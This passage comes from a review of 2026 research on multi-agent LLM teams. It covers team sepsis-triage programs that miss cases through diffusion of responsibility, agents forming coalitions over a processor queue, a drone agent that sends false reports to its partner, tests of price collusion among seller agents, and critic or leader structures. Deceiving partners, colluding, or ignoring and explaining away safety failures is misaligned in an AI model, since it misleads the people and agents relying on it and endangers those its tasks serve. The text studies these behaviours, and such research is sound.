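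Some of the other failures had little to do with rival interests. The agent placing the group order had almost always been sent the user's special request, but in a third to a half of episodes it ordered before the message reached its context (the text it could take into account). Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

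In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Firmer instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%. This is higher than the single agent's 84%, but the single agent did not receive those instructions.

### Teams with a common goal

A team can also behave less ethically than a single agent, even when its members have no conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this across 12 tasks in teams working towards a common goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause.

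In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000, discharging one costs \$500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below \$1,000. If the program treats $n$ patients, the average cost in dollars is

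$$500 + 35n.$$

Agents that stay within the budget can give at most 14 treatments, enough for half of the sepsis patients. Catching 27 of these patients costs at least \$1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

In the team version, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all built on the same model. The table shows how the share of sepsis cases the team caught differed from the share a single agent caught.

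| Model | Team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower |

The gap was largest for the most capable model here, but the same model had the smallest gap on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for others. Programmers who worked on separate parts were less likely to test the complete program. When they found that it missed sepsis cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

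These teams caught fewer cases, which generally meant spending less, but the transcripts suggest that members often neglected this trade-off instead of choosing it. It is therefore doubtful that a team can be described as a single agent that cares more about money than its members do individually. Lowering the price of treatment would help test this, because a team that valued savings would then treat more patients, whereas one that had never examined the complete program might not.

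### Coalitions over a scarce resource

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents directly conflicting interests. In one experiment, agents A, B and C shared one processor, and each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. Only the first 20 hours of processor time were cheap enough for them, so at most two of the three could finish. An agent that had just completed a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue.

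Agent A chose to move another agent in four of six trials, always to help agent C. It sometimes described this as creating an ally, and at other times as a free way to disrupt its competitors. C often helped A in return. The table shows the typical outcome with and without a fee for moving another agent. The first row follows from the rules if no agent moves another.

| Condition | Order of stages in the cheap hours | Agents that finish |
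|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves another agent | A, B, C | None |
| Moving an agent is free | A, C, A, C | A and C |
| Moving an agent costs \$80 | A, C, A | A |

Huang and colleagues treat the alliance between A and C as a harmful monopoly because it shuts out B. The alliance is unfair to B, but it completes as many jobs as the rules allow, whereas the ordinary queue completes none. The alliance was also limited. Once A had finished, it had nothing to gain by helping C again, and it didn't pay the \$80 fee to do so.

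Deception can also change who benefits without reducing the joint return. In another experiment, two simulated drones collected points from a grid. Only one could see the map, and its instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own second. Of its 128 reports to its partner, 72 were false. In the first round of one game, it reported that a square worth 2 was worth nothing and that a square worth 1 was worth 2. Its partner took the square worth 1, and the deceiver took the one worth 2. The pair still earned 3, the most they could earn from two squares that round.

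Individual incentives were more harmful when a group needed someone to accept a bad job. Three agents had to divide the three steps of a project, which failed if any step remained unclaimed after five rounds. All three runs failed when two of the steps paid very little for the time they took. The problem is similar to Cleanup, where every agent would rather harvest while others clean.

The evidence for collusion is weaker. Three sellers of the same product could exchange messages, and a run counted as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also described the sellers as patient and reward-seeking. If the prompt had no effect, a gap at least as large as one versus three runs out of five would still arise about half the time. The researchers also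 did not make one seller cut its price to see whether the others would punish it.

### Tribes and limited capacity

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varies how scarce a resource is. Seven devices repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only $C$ of them at a time. If no more than $C$ try, they win the round. If more try, the resource overloads and the devices that held back win. Each device has a tiny language model that predicts demand and a number that sets how strongly the device follows or opposes the prediction. In some versions, the devices adjust this number based on their results, but the language models never change.

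In the most elaborate version, a program also sorts the devices into tribes. It gives each device a loyalty score and moves it to a tribe with a similar outlook when the score falls too low. The devices usually ended up in two opposing tribes of three, with one left over. Because a program assigns the tribes, the study shows how tribes affect a shared resource, but not that language models form them on their own.

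Tribes affect overload because their members tend to act together. Three devices that try to use a resource at once will overload it if it has room for two, but not if it has room for four. Without tribes, even larger groups could act together. Adding tribes therefore reduced overload when the resource was scarce and slightly increased it when the resource was plentiful.

With room for only one device, the tribal version overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. In the simplest version, each device tries at random with probability $C/7$. The chance that more than one tries is then

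$$1 - \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^7 - \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^6 \approx 0.26.$$

This comparison favours the simple devices because the right rate of use is built into them. The adaptive devices with different models did better when there was room for four or more.

Johnson also reports that some tribe members profited from the scarcity, with a win rate of 84% when there was room for only one. But the resource overloaded in almost every round, so these members must have won mostly by staying away from it, and their high win rate doesn't mean that a tribe captured the resource.

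### Group size without competition

Large groups can develop a collective preference even when their members have nothing to compete over. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents from a larger population repeatedly chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and was not told to seek agreement across the population.

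The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", larger populations were more likely to settle on "African".

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

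GPT-4o agents had no clear initial preference between these words. In a small group, a few chance choices early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, chance variations tend to cancel out, so a small tendency in how agents respond to past meetings can determine the result.

Groups can reverse their members' preferences. Individual Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because an agent's initial preference may differ from how it responds to others' choices. The population is highly coordinated, and studying the group predicts its choice better than asking a single agent. Like the synergy Riedl found in the guessing game, this group-level structure can arise without a conflict of interest.

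The effect of team size is harder to isolate in the other studies. When Paliskara and colleagues compared computing teams of 4 and 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in the smaller teams to 10% in the larger ones. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

### Leaders, critics and vetoes

Designers can also structure a team by assigning authority. In the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer responsibility for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, nor did having them review each other's code or talk in a group chat.

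A leader also helped the computing teams. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone. But in the group-order task, letting only a leader place the order was barely better than running the episode again. A leader can make the same mistake as any other agent if it acts before reading its messages.

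*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes opposition between agents by design. Planners set the standards in advance, other agents carry out the work, and critics can veto the work and send it back for another attempt. Isotopes AI, the company that built the system, examined 522 sessions of financial analysis. Of these, 130 passed without a correction, 351 passed after critics sent work back, and users rejected the remaining 41.

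On a task that involved matching invoices to expenses, the system was right in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. The samples are small, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of opposition, because the system could make several attempts and used different models for writing and checking.

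Calling these agents rivals is somewhat misleading, because only their roles are opposed. A critic may reject another agent's work, but it gains nothing from that agent's failure, and both have the task of producing a correct report. Critics may have been more useful here than reviewers were in the sepsis task because a missing invoice number is easy to check against a stated requirement. Deciding how many patients to treat requires choosing between two goals, which a reviewer can't do with a veto alone.
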